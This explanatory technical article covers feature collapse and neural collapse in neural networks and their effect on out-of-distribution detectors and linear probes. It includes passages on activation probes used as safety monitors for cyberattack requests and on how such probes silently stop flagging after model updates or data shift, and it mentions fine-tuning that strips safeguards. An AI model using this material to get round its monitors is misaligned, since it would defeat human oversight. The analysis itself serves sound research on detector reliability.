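# Feature collapse in neural networks and its effect on detectors that read hidden representations

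## Hidden representations and the detectors that read them

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and the vector of these activations is the network's hidden representation of the input at that layer. Researchers also call this vector "features" or an "embedding". It may have 512 entries in a small image classifier, and it has several thousand in a language model of moderate size.

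Networks tend to represent similar inputs as similar vectors, so an input's vector carries information about it. Feature-based detectors use this information to flag inputs such as a photograph of something absent from the training set, an image that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier, or a request for help with a cyberattack. But training shapes the representation for the network's main task, not for the detector, and it can remove most of the information the detector needs without hurting performance on the main task. Researchers have called several different changes of this kind "feature collapse". In the strict sense, the term means that unfamiliar inputs receive nearly the same features as familiar ones.

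In-distribution (ID) inputs resemble the data the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. Many models are first trained on a large general corpus and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset for a particular task, in which case ID usually refers to the smaller dataset. For example, *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) treats film reviews as OOD for a classifier of newsgroup posts, regardless of what the general corpus contained. The paper also distinguishes semantic shift, where the new inputs belong to classes the classifier has no label for, from background shift, where the labels still apply but the domain or style has changed. Applying a sentiment classifier trained on one collection of film reviews to a different collection is an example of background shift.

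### Which layer to read

Most OOD detectors for images read the penultimate layer, which feeds the final linear classifier. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain that this layer is convenient because the training loss directly trains it to make the classes separable by a flat boundary, while any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. When they fitted linear classifiers at successive points of ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error on ImageNet's classes fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The classes therefore form groups near the output, and a new input can be near these groups or far from them.

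A detector that relies on the network's own confidence can miss abnormal inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that class probabilities can be very high for abnormal inputs far from the decision boundary. A linear classifier becomes more confident the further an input is from its boundary, even in regions with no training examples.

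The penultimate layer is convenient, but it can hold less information about the input than any layer before it. Later layers compute their activations from earlier ones, so they can discard information about the input but never add any. Alain and Bengio state this through the data processing inequality: if Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then Z holds no more information about X than Y does. The lost information can make a large difference to detection. When Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with house-number images as the OOD set, their basic detector caught 54.5% of the OOD images while accepting 95% of the ID ones. Adding scores from lower layers raised the detection rate to 91.5%.

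Later evidence on the best layer is mixed. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) scored every layer of seven vision models and found that the final layer was the best single choice in most of them. Their method favours the final layer because it passes each layer's features through the model's existing output head, which was trained on final-layer features. Even so, combining three to six well-chosen layers gave the largest gains. The best depth also depends on the OOD data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that texture photographs and corrupted ImageNet images separate better in earlier layers, while other test sets separate best at the end of the network.

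The case for using middle layers is stronger in language models. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that some intermediate layer nearly always beat the final one across 32 text-embedding tasks, by 2% to 16% on average. The tasks covered classification, clustering and reranking rather than OOD detection, but builders of safety monitors have also settled on middle layers.

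### Three detectors

Write h(x) for the representation of an input x. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far h(x) lies from the nearest class mean, and rescales each direction by how widely the training data spread along it. From the training set one computes the mean μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which pools the deviations of all training features from their own class means. The squared distance to class c is

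d²(x, c) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

and the detector flags x when the smallest of these distances exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the features have two dimensions, the class mean is (0, 0) and the covariance is diag(4, 1). For an input at (2, 2), the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 + 2²/1 = 1 + 4 = 5. The input is equally far from the mean along both axes, but the second axis contributes four times as much because the class has a quarter of the variance along it. An input at (4, 0) is further from the mean in ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4.

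If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and all classes share the covariance Σ, then d² equals −2 times the log density of the input under that class, plus a constant. Real features often break both conditions. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two strong ImageNet classifiers at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The detector accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in the NINCO benchmark when it used the more accurate classifier's features, but only 31.3% with the other's, so a classifier's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector will work on its features. They attributed these errors to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied far more than the Gaussian model allows, so that unfamiliar images with short vectors passed as familiar. Dividing every vector by its length first consistently improved detection across 44 models.

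The nearest-neighbour detector drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescale every feature vector to length one, z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and store the rescaled vectors of the whole training set. For a new input they find the k-th closest stored vector, z₍ₖ₎, and use the distance

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

as the score. A large value means that few training examples lie nearby. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and again with 95% of ID images accepted, this detector let through 29.2% of OOD images averaged over five test sets, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The average hides a split. Mahalanobis was far better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and far worse on images of places (83.5% against 47.8%), so neither rule is simply the better one.

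Both distances need only ID data. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should catch, and in return it can target a specific property such as harmful intent. Its score is

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

where fitting on the labelled examples sets the weight vector w and the offset b. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes, only the component of the features along w affects the score; movement at right angles to w changes nothing.

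Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind fitted to a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages the linear score over all the tokens (word fragments) of a prompt and triggers a safeguard when the average passes a threshold. More elaborate designs performed as well as much larger language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes now running in Gemini. A frozen probe is one that a developer fits on one version of a model and applies unchanged to a later version.

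### Spread between classes and within them

The covariance of the features splits into two parts, and the split shows where a detector's signal can come from. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write it for classes of equal size as

Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W

The total covariance Σ_T measures how features scatter around the overall mean. Its between-class part Σ_B measures how the class means scatter around the overall mean, and its within-class part Σ_W measures how features scatter around their own class mean. The shared matrix Σ in the Mahalanobis formula is Σ_W.

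If we add a second class to the small example, with its mean at (6, 0) and the same spread, the overall mean becomes (3, 0). The class means lie 3 to either side of it along the first axis, so Σ_B = diag(9, 0), Σ_W = diag(4, 1) and Σ_T = diag(13, 1). The input at (2, 2) has squared distance 5 from the first class and 16/4 + 4/1 = 8 from the second, so its score stays at 5. Of those 5 units, 4 come from the second axis, along which the class means do not differ. The detector therefore draws most of its signal from an axis that a classifier does not need to tell these two classes apart.

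This also happens in more than two dimensions. The means of C classes can differ along at most C − 1 independent directions, so with ten classes and 512 features, the class means are identical along at least 503 independent directions. Much of the information that distinguishes unusual inputs may lie in those directions, and the training loss does little to preserve it.

### Measuring a detector

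AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive above a random negative. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that papers disagree on whether ID or OOD is the positive class, so "FPR95" refers to two different quantities.

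A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a bad FPR95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector based on the classifier's output confidence, on a CIFAR-10 model with house numbers as the OOD set. ODIN's AUROC was 0.90, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it also accepted 51% of the house numbers.

AUROC can also miss a detector failure caused by a change in the underlying model, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) observe in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any transformation that preserves this order leaves the whole curve unchanged. Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts at 2, 3 and 4 and three harmless ones at −2, −1 and 0, and flags any prompt that scores above 1. It makes no mistakes. If an update to the model lowers every score by 4, AUROC is still 1 because the harmful prompts still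 outrank the harmless ones, but the probe no longer flags any of them. FPR95 also misses this failure when evaluators recompute its threshold from fresh ID scores, as they normally do.

A similar failure occurs when the data change instead of the model. Tsatsos set thresholds for four probes so that each caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, XSTest. On toxic prompts from another, OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34%. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately, with AUROC falling from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, but a reader could hardly tell from those figures alone that the probes missed about two-thirds or more of the toxic prompts.

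### The shared assumption

All three detectors assume that inputs which differ in the way that matters receive different features. If h(x) = h(x′), then d², r_k and s are each the same for x and x′, and so is any other score computed from that layer. Distance detectors need something stronger still: OOD inputs must land far from the ID ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) presses this point. Such detectors test whether an input's features are unusual, which is not the same as testing whether the input came from a different distribution, and where the two come apart the errors are irreducible. The objection is sound as a matter of logic. How much it matters in practice depends on how often training makes the two come apart, and that can happen in four ways:

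- OOD inputs overlap with ID features (feature collapse in the strict sense).
- The features of each class shrink to a point (neural collapse).
- Some directions lose nearly all their variance (rank collapse).
- Features move after an update to the model (representation drift).

How to repair a detector depends on whether the information it needs has been lost or has only moved. If two inputs have become identical at a layer, no new detector on that layer can tell them apart, so the detector must read an earlier layer or the network must be trained differently. If the features have only moved, refitting the detector or resetting its threshold may be enough.

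One cause of these changes, "adversarial fine-tuning", can mean adversarial training, in which developers train or fine-tune a model on deliberately perturbed inputs to make it robust. It can also mean harmful fine-tuning, in which someone removes a model's safeguards by training it on harmful examples. Feature collapse is different from model collapse, in which generative models get worse when trained on the output of earlier models, and from mode collapse, in which a generator narrows to a few kinds of output.

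## Unfamiliar inputs mapped onto familiar features

The strict sense of "feature collapse" comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020). An out-of-distribution (OOD) input x collapses when its features h(x) are nearly the same as the features h(x′) of some in-distribution (ID) input x′, even though x and x′ are far apart.

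The follow-up paper *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that classifies points in the plane, where the two classes are Gaussian blobs. A grid of unrelated points is also passed through the trained network. An unconstrained network maps the plane onto a single line, and one grid point, marked with a star, starts far from both blobs but ends up on top of class data. When the network is constrained to preserve distances, the points keep their relative positions.

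Ordinary classification gives a network no reason to avoid mapping unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features. In the 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues consider inputs with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a little noise, the label is the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂, so a network can drop it, and the input (1, 1000) then gets the same features as (1, 0). A detector should flag that input if x₂ is a medical reading, because the value is very abnormal, but not if x₂ is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The training data can't be used to tell which case applies.

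Test accuracy does not reveal the problem either. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but in one of them, the two classes' features overlapped when projected onto two dimensions. The paper also calls this feature collapse, although the overlap is between two familiar classes and involves no OOD input.

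### Why deep kernel learning can reward collapse

A classifier merely tolerates collapse. In deep kernel learning, the training objective can actively favour it.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs correlate. Common kernels fade with distance, so the model becomes uncertain far from its training data. Distances between raw images mean little, so deep kernel learning applies the kernel to a network's features instead, as k(h(x), h(x′)). Training adjusts the network and the kernel together to maximise the log marginal likelihood of the training labels y:

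log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant

K contains the kernel values for all pairs of the N training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term penalizes complexity, and the second measures how well the model fits the data.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) proved that the data-fit term always equals −N/2 at the optimum, provided that training can rescale the kernel and the noise. To see why, write K + σ²I = sA, where s is the overall scale. The objective becomes

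log p(y) = −(N/2) log s − ½ log|A| − yᵀA⁻¹y/(2s) + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = yᵀA⁻¹y/N. At this value, the third term equals −N/2 for any kernel. Ober and colleagues argue that s can't be lowered much without spoiling the fit. Training would then raise the likelihood mainly by lowering log|A|, which it can do by making the training points as correlated as possible.

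Suppose two training points each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and k with each other, and the noise is 0.01. The determinant of A is then 1.01² − k², which equals 1.0201 when k = 0 and 0.0201 when k = 1. Giving the two points identical features, which moves k from 0 to 1, therefore raises −½ log|A| by 1.96.

In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), who include the originators of deep kernel learning, dispute this argument. The best value of s depends on the kernel and the labels through yᵀA⁻¹y, so the term −(N/2) log s still carries information about the fit. They also point out that the original argument would apply to ordinary kernels, because a kernel that fades very slowly also drives the determinant towards zero. Yet ordinary Gaussian processes do not fit near-straight lines to everything.

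The algebra supports their argument, and the two-point example shows the size of the effect. With s at its best value, the quantity to minimise is log s + ½ log|A|. If both labels are 1, moving k from 0 to 1 lowers it by 2.65. If the labels are 1 and −1, the same move raises it by 2.65, because s must grow from about 1 to 100 to explain two different labels at one location. The objective therefore favours merging training points whose labels agree and penalises merging those whose labels differ. In the 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues give an informal proof that the likelihood can grow without bound as features merge and the noise shrinks, but for two points this holds only when the labels agree.

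A second gap separates the derivation from feature collapse in the strict sense. K contains only training inputs, so the objective can explain why training features crowd together but does not determine where the network maps OOD inputs. A network that flattens its input space to bring training points together may well bring other points with them, as in the two-blob example, but experiments have to show this.

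Some of the crowding is well documented. Ober and colleagues fitted a deep kernel to 200 points on a line and found a data-fit term near −100, as their result predicts, and correlations close to 1 across the whole range. Runs with weaker correlations had a worse likelihood. The correction by Wilson and colleagues changes the explanation for these findings but does not overturn them. A network can also merge selected points, whereas a single length scale in an ordinary kernel affects all points at once.

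### The test with house numbers

The 2021 paper tests two deep-kernel methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, each trained on CIFAR-10 with and without a constraint that preserves distances. The test uses their uncertainty to separate CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

| Method | AUROC, unconstrained VGG-19 | AUROC, constrained wide residual network | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
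|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but could not distinguish house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. However, the comparison also changes the architecture. VGG-19 is a plain stack of layers, while a wide residual network adds each block's input to its output. In the same paper, an ordinary wide residual network with a softmax output and no constraint already reached 0.932. Its output layer also differs, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the constraint either. Isolating it would require testing the same deep-kernel method on the same residual network with and without the constraint.

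This detector's chance-level score of 0.498 does not establish that the features had lost the information. GPDNN reached 0.876 with the same type of backbone, so the method on top and its training matter a good deal.

Franchi and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, training ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, on CIFAR-10 with and without the constraint and averaging over three seeds. With the constraint, AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.803 to 0.840, and accuracy barely changed. This gain is far smaller than the jump from 0.498 to 0.959. They scored inputs by the highest class probability, so the result is only indirect evidence about detectors that measure distance or density in the features.

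### Preserving distances

The proposed remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires that for every pair of inputs

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂

The lower bound keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. If L₁ = 0.5, an input at distance 10 from every training example has features at distance 5 or more from all of theirs, so its features cannot match those of any training example. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, so small changes to a familiar image do not move its features far from those of its class. Smoothness alone does not prevent feature collapse, because a function that gives every input the same features satisfies any upper bound.

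Researchers have tried to enforce the constraint in three main ways.

**Gradient penalties.** DUQ, the method in the 2020 paper, learns a centre for each class and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest one. If K_c(x) is the similarity of x to the centre of class c, DUQ adds this term to the training loss:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The penalty is two-sided, so it penalizes gradients that are too small as well as too large. A one-sided version, which penalizes only large gradients, gave much worse uncertainty on the crescents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The penalty controls the gradient of a single number. Movement at right angles to that gradient leaves the number unchanged to first order, so the network could still collapse in all those directions.

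DUQ has also been hard to scale. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100 and attributed the failure to noisy class centres. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but suggests the gradient penalty as the cause. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation and choosing the settings carefully made it possible to train the model.

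**Spectral normalisation with residual connections.** A residual block computes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weights in g to limit how far each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If g as a whole stretches no difference by more than a factor c < 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

The identity path preserves the difference between inputs, and g is too weak to cancel it. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.95, one block preserves at least 5% of the distance between two inputs, while four blocks are guaranteed to preserve only 0.05⁴ of it, or about six millionths. Real networks may preserve far more than this worst case, but the guarantee does not ensure that they will.

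**Reversible networks** use only invertible layers and never reduce the size of the representation. They can satisfy the constraint exactly, but they need much more memory and can be difficult to train. Invertibility alone is also not enough for a distance detector, because an invertible network can still place two different inputs very close together.

In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) build the whole function from a convex network, so that two parameters directly set the bounds on its sensitivity. They do this because gradient penalties don't guarantee any bounds, and constraints on individual layers give only loose bounds on the whole network. In a simple test, they fitted the line y = 50x under an upper limit on the slope. Their model fitted the line once the limit reached 50, but a spectrally normalised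 network needed a limit of about 100.

### Four methods and what their output layers add

Three later methods use spectral normalisation and differ mainly in how they estimate uncertainty from features. SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process. DUE, from the 2021 paper, approximates the Gaussian process differently, by summarising the training data with a small set of learned points. DDU trains an ordinary classifier, then fits one Gaussian per class to its features.

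Both the features and the output layer matter for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) tested each half of SNGP separately on the crescents in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. With spectral normalisation alone, the ordinary output layer stayed confident far from the data. With the Gaussian process alone, the model also stayed confident there, especially near the OOD points, because the network's features were degenerate. The model became uncertain away from the training data only when it used both.

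An output layer can also fail on its own. In a one-dimensional example in the 2021 paper, SNGP was suitably uncertain outside the training range when trained on 1,000 points. When trained on a million points, it was as confident outside the range as inside it, because its approximation becomes more certain everywhere as data accumulate. DUE did not have this problem.

Results for DDU suggest that a simple density estimate can be enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested how well each method distinguished CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, using the same wide residual architecture and averaging over 25 runs. DDU reached an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.940 for SNGP, 0.937 for DUQ and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. Neither SNGP nor DUQ improved on an ordinary network's softmax entropy, which scored 0.944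 on this pair of datasets. DDU differs from the ordinary network in both the constraint and the density score, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to its advantage.

### What the constraint guarantees in practice

The theory does not cover the image networks that these methods use. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that a function that reduces dimension cannot be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, while DUE's features have 640, so at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small change leaves the features the same to first order. Smith and colleagues take many small steps along such directions, choosing a new direction after each step. As the steps get smaller, the change in the features approaches zero, while the total distance from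 the starting image stays large. Their algorithm uses this to search for colliding images, which differ but have nearly the same features.

The other departure is the size of the constant, c. The guarantee for a residual block needs c < 1, but DUE used c = 3 on CIFAR-10, the lowest value that preserved good accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, also makes the guarantee harder to meet. In ordinary trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that 95% of the stretching factors in these layers exceeded 1, and some reached about 12. DUE constrained these factors, but SNGP did not.

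Smith and colleagues offer a weaker explanation for why the methods can work anyway. Residual networks shrink an image by discarding pixels at regular intervals, which destroys fine patterns but can leave coarse ones intact. Smith and colleagues prove that a constrained residual block preserves distances between blurred versions of two images, as long as the images differ mainly in their coarse structure. They could not prove that this condition holds through the intermediate layers, although their experiments suggest that the conclusion still holds under some violations of the assumptions. The analysis supports only this narrow claim about coarse differences, though Mukhoti and colleagues cite it as support for the broader view that spectral normalisation makes networks bi-Lipschitz.

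### Pixel distance and meaning

Even if a network were guaranteed to preserve distances between inputs perfectly, these would be the wrong distances for many purposes. Shifting a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixel values without changing what it depicts, while adding a small unfamiliar object may change only a few. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming a distance that reflects meaning, such as the semantic similarity of two sentences instead of the number of edits between them, but spectral normalisation controls ordinary Euclidean distance.

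Postels and colleagues think this mismatch explains why, when they varied the strength of the distance-preserving constraint, they found no strong relationship with either OOD detection or the ability to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. If preserving distance made these detectors work, a stronger constraint should generally improve detection.

A well-spread feature space doesn't necessarily help a detector tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, because an input can look unusual and still be easy to classify. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, DDU separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for an ordinary network's softmax entropy.

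Preserving irrelevant differences can also make a network perform worse. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on coloured ones. The constraint made the networks keep colour in their features, and accuracy on the coloured digits fell. The drop was much larger in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. When Franchi and colleagues imposed the constraint on a segmentation network for street scenes, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 68.9% to 54.0%. The AUROC for OOD detection also fell slightly, from 0.862 to 0.842.

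### Do small constants cause collapse?

Franchi and colleagues also argue that small Lipschitz constants can themselves increase feature collapse. If X follows a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in each direction, and f is a function with a single output and Lipschitz constant L, then

P(|f(X) − E f(X)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²σ²))

A smaller L concentrates the outputs more tightly around their mean. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) repeat the argument in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*.

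The inequality is correct, but it does not establish the conclusion because it limits only the absolute spread of the features. A detector depends on how far an OOD input lies from the ID features relative to the spread of those features. For example, halving every feature vector halves L but leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged once the detector is refitted. The inequality also involves only the upper constant, while the lower constant is meant to prevent collapse. The objection does count against methods that limit stretching without securing a useful lower bound, which may describe many real networks.

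Both groups drop the constraint and compare features with a set of learned reference vectors, or prototypes. With 128 prototypes, Franchi and colleagues' version reached an AUROC of 0.872 against house numbers, compared with 0.840 for their constrained network. AUROC varied erratically with the number of prototypes, at 0.848 with 16 and 0.813 with 32. On street scenes, the method kept the overlap at 69.3% and raised AUROC to 0.882. The authors acknowledge that it cannot guarantee that the underlying features separate ID from OOD inputs.

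### Residual connections, reconstruction and pretraining

Charpentier and colleagues compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint to find out which part of the remedy helps most. The full constraint reduced collapse in toy examples, but residual connections accounted for most of the benefit. The full constraint improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but gave no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images. Much of the improvement in the test with house numbers therefore plausibly came from the change from VGG-19 to a residual network.

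They also tested reconstruction, which trains a second network to rebuild the input from the features. Some features that did not help classification still collapsed completely, even though one might expect reconstruction to preserve everything. Any gains in detection were small and did not extend to harder tasks. Franchi and colleagues found something similar for MIR, a method based on reconstruction, which scored 0.757 against house numbers, compared with 0.803 for their ordinary network.

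It is less clear how much the constraint helps large pretrained networks. Spectral normalisation changes a network's weights, so applying it to a finished pretrained model requires retraining at least part of that model. The original SNGP work included BERT, a language model, and reported OOD detection competitive with an ensemble, but SNGP also changes the output layer, so this result does not isolate the effect of the constraint. The methods remain in use. The uncertainty estimation library *probly* (2026) offers both DUQ and DDU, and the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents them as its two methods based on feature space.

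Pretraining can greatly improve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Charpentier and colleagues trained DUE on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50 and averaged its OOD detection score over five datasets. The score was 80.0 without pretraining, 81.7 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 90.2 after pretraining on ImageNet. Through broad pretraining, a network can learn distinctions that the smaller task does not need, which may keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones without an explicit constraint on distance. The experiment did not vary the constraint alongside the pretraining data, so it does not show how much the constraint adds once a network has good pretrained features.

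## Neural collapse: each class shrinking to a point

A network can keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones and still lose nearly all the detail within its familiar classes. If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse. They trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, with three architectures and a range of learning rates, and followed the last-layer features through what they call the terminal phase of training, which begins when training error reaches zero. In practice, they set the start of this phase at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% on ImageNet), because wrong labels can prevent a perfect score.

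### The four properties

Let C be the number of classes, μ_G the mean of all training features, and m_c = μ_c − μ_G the class mean measured from there. The final layer has a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for each class. As training proceeds:

- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0, so every training feature converges to its class mean.
- NC2, symmetry: all the m_c approach the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
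- NC3, self-duality: w_c/‖w_c‖ − m_c/‖m_c‖ → 0, so each weight vector points at its own class mean.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the largest w_c · h + b_c becomes the class whose mean lies closest to h.

With three classes, the pattern fits in a plane. If μ_G is at the origin and the features are scaled so that the class means have length 1, the means lie at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). They are 120° apart, so the cosine between any two is −½. All training images of the first class have features at (1, 0), the three weight vectors point in the same directions as the means, and the decision boundaries cut the plane into three equal wedges. Papyan and colleagues plotted this pattern from measurements of three CIFAR-10 classes between epochs 2 and 350. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96°, and the pattern spans nine dimensions.

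The usual measure of NC1 is

tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

where Σ_B† inverts the between-class covariance along directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. In the two-class example with Σ_W = diag(4, 1) and Σ_B = diag(9, 0), it equals (4/9 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.22. The spread along the second axis contributes nothing, although the Mahalanobis detector took most of its signal from that axis. A measured NC1 near zero therefore doesn't prove that the features have lost their variation in the directions a detector may need.

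### Why cross-entropy leads there

Leaving out the offsets, the cross-entropy loss for an example of class y with features h is

log(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(−(w_y − w_c) · h))

Once the network classifies an example correctly, making the features and weight vectors longer always lowers this loss. Weight decay discourages this by penalizing the squared size of the weights. Theorists usually simplify the problem by treating each feature vector as a free variable with a limit or penalty on its length. Most of the pattern then follows from two short arguments.

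For fixed weights the loss is a convex function of h. By Jensen's inequality, moving all the features of a class to their mean cannot raise the average loss, and it reduces their average squared length. If the objective also penalizes squared length, its minimum therefore has no spread within a class, which is NC1.

The symmetric arrangement in NC2 gives every pair of classes the widest possible margin for vectors of a given length. If C unit vectors all have the same cosine q between them, their sum has squared length C + C(C − 1)q. This can't be negative, so q is at least −1/(C − 1), and the symmetric arrangement reaches this limit.

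Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, quote a bound by Graf and colleagues that combines both arguments. If no feature is longer than ρ, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, the average loss satisfies

loss ≥ log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−ρ‖W‖√C/(C − 1)))

Only the fully collapsed arrangement reaches the minimum loss. With three classes, and features and weight vectors all of length 2, that minimum is about 0.005. If the three class directions were at right angles to one another instead, the loss would be about 0.036.

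Real networks approach this optimum to different degrees. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (Pan and Cao, 2026) found stronger collapse in networks with lower loss, suitable weight decay and batch normalisation. According to *Neural Collapse by Design*, the two most popular methods for training classifiers almost never reach full collapse in practice, so studies of detection compare degrees of collapse. The argument also covers only the last layer. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* proves that collapse in several layers at once is not generally optimal, even in a model with free features.

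### How it differs from overfitting

Neural collapse sets in after a network has fitted its training data, when test accuracy may still be rising. Training this long does not always cause overfitting, in which a network performs worse on new data because it has fitted its training data too closely. Papyan and colleagues compared test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error and at the last epoch. It rose in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. In the other three, it fell by 0.6 points for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, 1.0 points for a ResNet on ImageNet, and 2.7 points for a DenseNet on ImageNet.

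Collapse on the training set does not imply collapse on new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) demonstrates this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data accompanied worse test performance or worse transfer to other tasks. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) found that test accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved along with collapse, which is compatible with these results because the paper measured collapse on the test images.

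If the training features have collapsed much further than the features of new familiar images, the Mahalanobis detector's Σ_W will be too small, and familiar images will also get large distances.

### How it differs from feature collapse

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines feature collapse broadly, as different inputs receiving identical features, so neural collapse counts as feature collapse within each familiar class. Feature collapse in the strict sense concerns OOD inputs, which NC1 to NC4 do not cover because they involve only training data. In the three-class picture, an unfamiliar image may land at the origin or outside the plane, where a detector can easily find it. It may also land exactly at (1, 0), where no detector reading that layer can find it.

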